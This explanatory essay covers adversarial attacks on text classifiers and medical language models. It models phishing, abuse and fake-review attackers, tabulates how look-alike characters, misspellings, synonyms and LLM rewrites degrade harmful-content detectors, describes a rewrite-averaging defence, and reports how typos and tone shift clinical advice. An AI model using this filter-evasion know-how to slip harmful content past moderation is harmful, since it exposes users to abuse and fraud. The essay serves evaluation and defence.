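Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally have to fool a program that detects copyrighted video, but their viewers want the stream to work and gladly put up with odd cropping.

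In another of their examples, a banned visitor tries to fool a face-recognition camera. The visitor's disguise has to look like an ordinary face if guards are watching, but the visitor can wear anything if the camera is unattended. The software is the same either way, so testing it alone cannot show whether the disguise needs to look natural.

Most attacks on text start with a given message, but a spammer can write an advertisement from scratch. An attacker can also submit unaltered texts until the system gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". In experiments by Chen and colleagues, BERT mislabelled 7.9% of the unaltered texts in one collection of product reviews, and an attack success rate leaves out these errors.

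### Four messages and their readers

Suppose an attacker sends n messages, a share p gets past the filter, and a share q of those has the intended effect. The expected number of successes is

n × p × q

Attack success rates help to estimate p. The meaning of q depends on who reads the message and what the attacker needs from them.

| Message | Who reads it | What they must believe | Constraint that binds | What to measure |
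|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comment | The target and other users | Nothing about who or what produced it | The abuse must be understandable | Share that passes the filter and still reads as abuse; time until removal |
| Phishing message | The recipient | That the sender is genuine | Non-suspicion, with a working link or request | Share of recipients who act on it in an ordinary inbox |
| Fake review | Shoppers and perhaps moderators | That a customer wrote it and means it | Non-suspicion and the intended verdict | Trust in the review and its effect on opinion, compared with genuine reviews |
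| Document that only software reads | Nobody | Nothing | Whatever the software requires | Errors per number of attempts, including unaltered documents |

For abusive comments, q is the share that readers understand as abuse. Chen and colleagues are right that suspicion does not prevent the harm here, since the target can see the odd spelling and still feel the insult. Noticing may shorten the harm, though, if users report the comment. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a less obvious attack may go undetected for longer and be easier to deny.

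A phishing message has to win the recipient's trust. Cybersecurity courses teach people to look for errors and poor writing, as Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) note in *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human*, an earlier version of their study of suspicion ratings. Dyrmishi and colleagues are therefore right that awkward wording can ruin an attack that has already gotten past the filter.

But suspicion usually lowers q without reducing it to zero. In an invented example, an attacker sends 10,000 copies of a clumsy message. If 60% pass the filter and 2% of recipients respond, the attacker gets 120 victims. A more polished version might pass only 30% of the time but persuade 5% of recipients, for 150 victims. The clumsy version is less effective but still a threat. To compare the two, researchers would need to measure responses among people reading their mail normally, because asking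 people to look for tampering puts them on guard.

A fake review also has to win readers' trust and convey the intended opinion of the product. The ratings by Chen and colleagues do not test this, because they define a fake review's harmful meaning as being inauthentic or untrue. A review full of misspellings can therefore score 2 even if every shopper dismisses it. The reviews altered by DeepWordBug scored 2.00. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues comes closer because it measured both readers' suspicion and the verdict they took from a review, though it did not ask whether they would buy anything.

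The same review can serve different aims. A seller who only wants to raise a product's average star rating, which the website calculates, may not need anyone to read the text. The review then resembles the fourth case, a document that only software reads.

Some documents are read only by a program, such as a statement attached to an insurance claim that the program approves without a person opening the file. An attacker can word the statement as strangely as they like, because no person has to understand it or find it believable. But if the insurer has people check a random sample of approved claims, the attacker also has to avoid looking suspicious, and the relevant measure becomes the share of altered claims that get past both the program and the human check.

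### Harmful content under attack

A platform that filters hate speech or misinformation may face several of these attackers at once. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) collects results from earlier studies of such filters. The performance losses were large at every level of alteration.

| Alteration | What the model detects | Measure | Before | Under attack |
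|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike and invisible characters | Hate speech | Accuracy | 91.8% | 13.1% |
| Misspellings | Spam | F1 | 82% | 44% |
| Word-level changes | Misinformation | Accuracy | 77.8% | 22.7% |
| Synonyms | Machine-written text | AUC | 99.6% | 51.1% |

Readers cannot see most look-alike characters, but they can see misspellings and may notice strange synonyms. Each of these changes badly damaged the performance of at least one detector. The rows do not show which alteration is most damaging, because the studies used different models, texts and measures. Results varied widely even for a single kind of alteration. Rewrites by language models succeeded 15.7% of the time against a misinformation detector and 90.7% against a hate speech detector.

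Chai and colleagues adopt a definition of an adversarial attack from image research, under which the altered version must be perceptually indistinguishable from the original. One of their own examples does not meet this definition. It changes "I want to kill you" into a wish to send the reader to heaven, which keeps the threat but is plainly worded differently. Their defence relies only on the original and altered texts having the same meaning.

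One defense uses a language model to write several new versions of an incoming text. A detector scores the original and each new version for harmfulness, and the program averages the scores. Suppose an altered threat scores 0.30, below a cutoff of 0.50, while five rewrites score 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. The average is 4.05/6, or about 0.68, so the filter flags the threat. An attacker now has to find a wording whose rewrites also get past the detector.

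Chai and colleagues also use several detectors. At first, their program gives more weight to texts on which the detectors agree, and to detectors whose scores vary little between versions of the same text. A neural network then adjusts the weights, because a detector can be consistent without being accurate, for example by calling everything harmless. They train the detectors and this network in turn on altered texts, using separate data for each. They report that the method detects hate speech, rumours and extremist content more accurately under attack.

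The method depends on the language model keeping the harmful meaning when it rewrites a text. That is doubtful for abuse, because a model may tone it down. *From Insight to Exploit* found that paraphrasing hateful tweets rarely corrected GPT-4o's answers. Platforms should therefore check both how many altered texts the detector catches and whether people still find the rewrites abusive.

### When patients make the typos

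Some people change a model's answer without trying to. A patient who writes to a clinic in a hurry may leave typos and extra spaces, or describe a symptom dramatically. These messages can affect a model in similar ways to adversarial examples, but they are not adversarial because nobody altered them to cause an error.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message* (2025), tested this with 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions that depend on a patient's sex. They made nine altered versions of each message. Seven changed or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or colourful, or added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces. The other two put all the text in lower or upper case.

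GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med then gave advice on the original and altered messages. The researchers recorded whether each model advised patients to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician or receive other clinical resources. They compared the advice with answers based on clinicians' annotations.

The table shows some of the average differences, in percentage points, from the results for unaltered messages. The first two columns count changes in advice in any direction, and the last two count changes towards less care.

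| Alteration | Home-care advice changed | Visit advice changed | Less care, home-care question | Less care, visit question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.01 | 3.14 | 0.96 | 1.90 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 0.94 | 3.55 | 3.95 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.78 | 1.84 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| Colourful tone | 12.93 | 5.42 | 6.52 | 3.77 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 0.96 for typos. Typos often changed the home-care advice but did not clearly shift it towards less care overall. A colourful tone did more damage, raising the rate of home-care errors that gave patients too little care by 5.90 points.

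The results for tone are harder to interpret than those for typos. A small Llama model rewrote the messages to change their tone, and the colourful versions came out 10% to 15% longer. Some of the effect may come from the extra length or from details that the rewriting changed. Simple text rules added the typos and left the length almost the same.

The changes affected some patients more than others. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. The models' clinical accuracy also fell when the researchers tested seven of the changes in simulated conversations based on 1,333 other cases. All four models date from before 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

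When a patient messages a clinic about symptoms, it doesn't matter whether anyone notices that the wording has been altered. The patient has nothing to hide, and a nurse who sees a typo can read past it. A suspicion rate would measure how odd the message looks, which has no bearing on whether the patient needs an appointment. The test should check whether the altered message gets the same correct advice as the original, since both describe the same symptoms.

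A clinic cannot answer that question from exam scores alone. Abinitha Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test these models on medical exam questions, then use them for different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is. A clinic would learn more by measuring how often realistic typos and changes of tone make a model's advice wrong. It should count missed care separately from unnecessary care and compare the results across groups of patients. It should also run each unaltered message several times, because a model's advice may vary even when the message stays the same.
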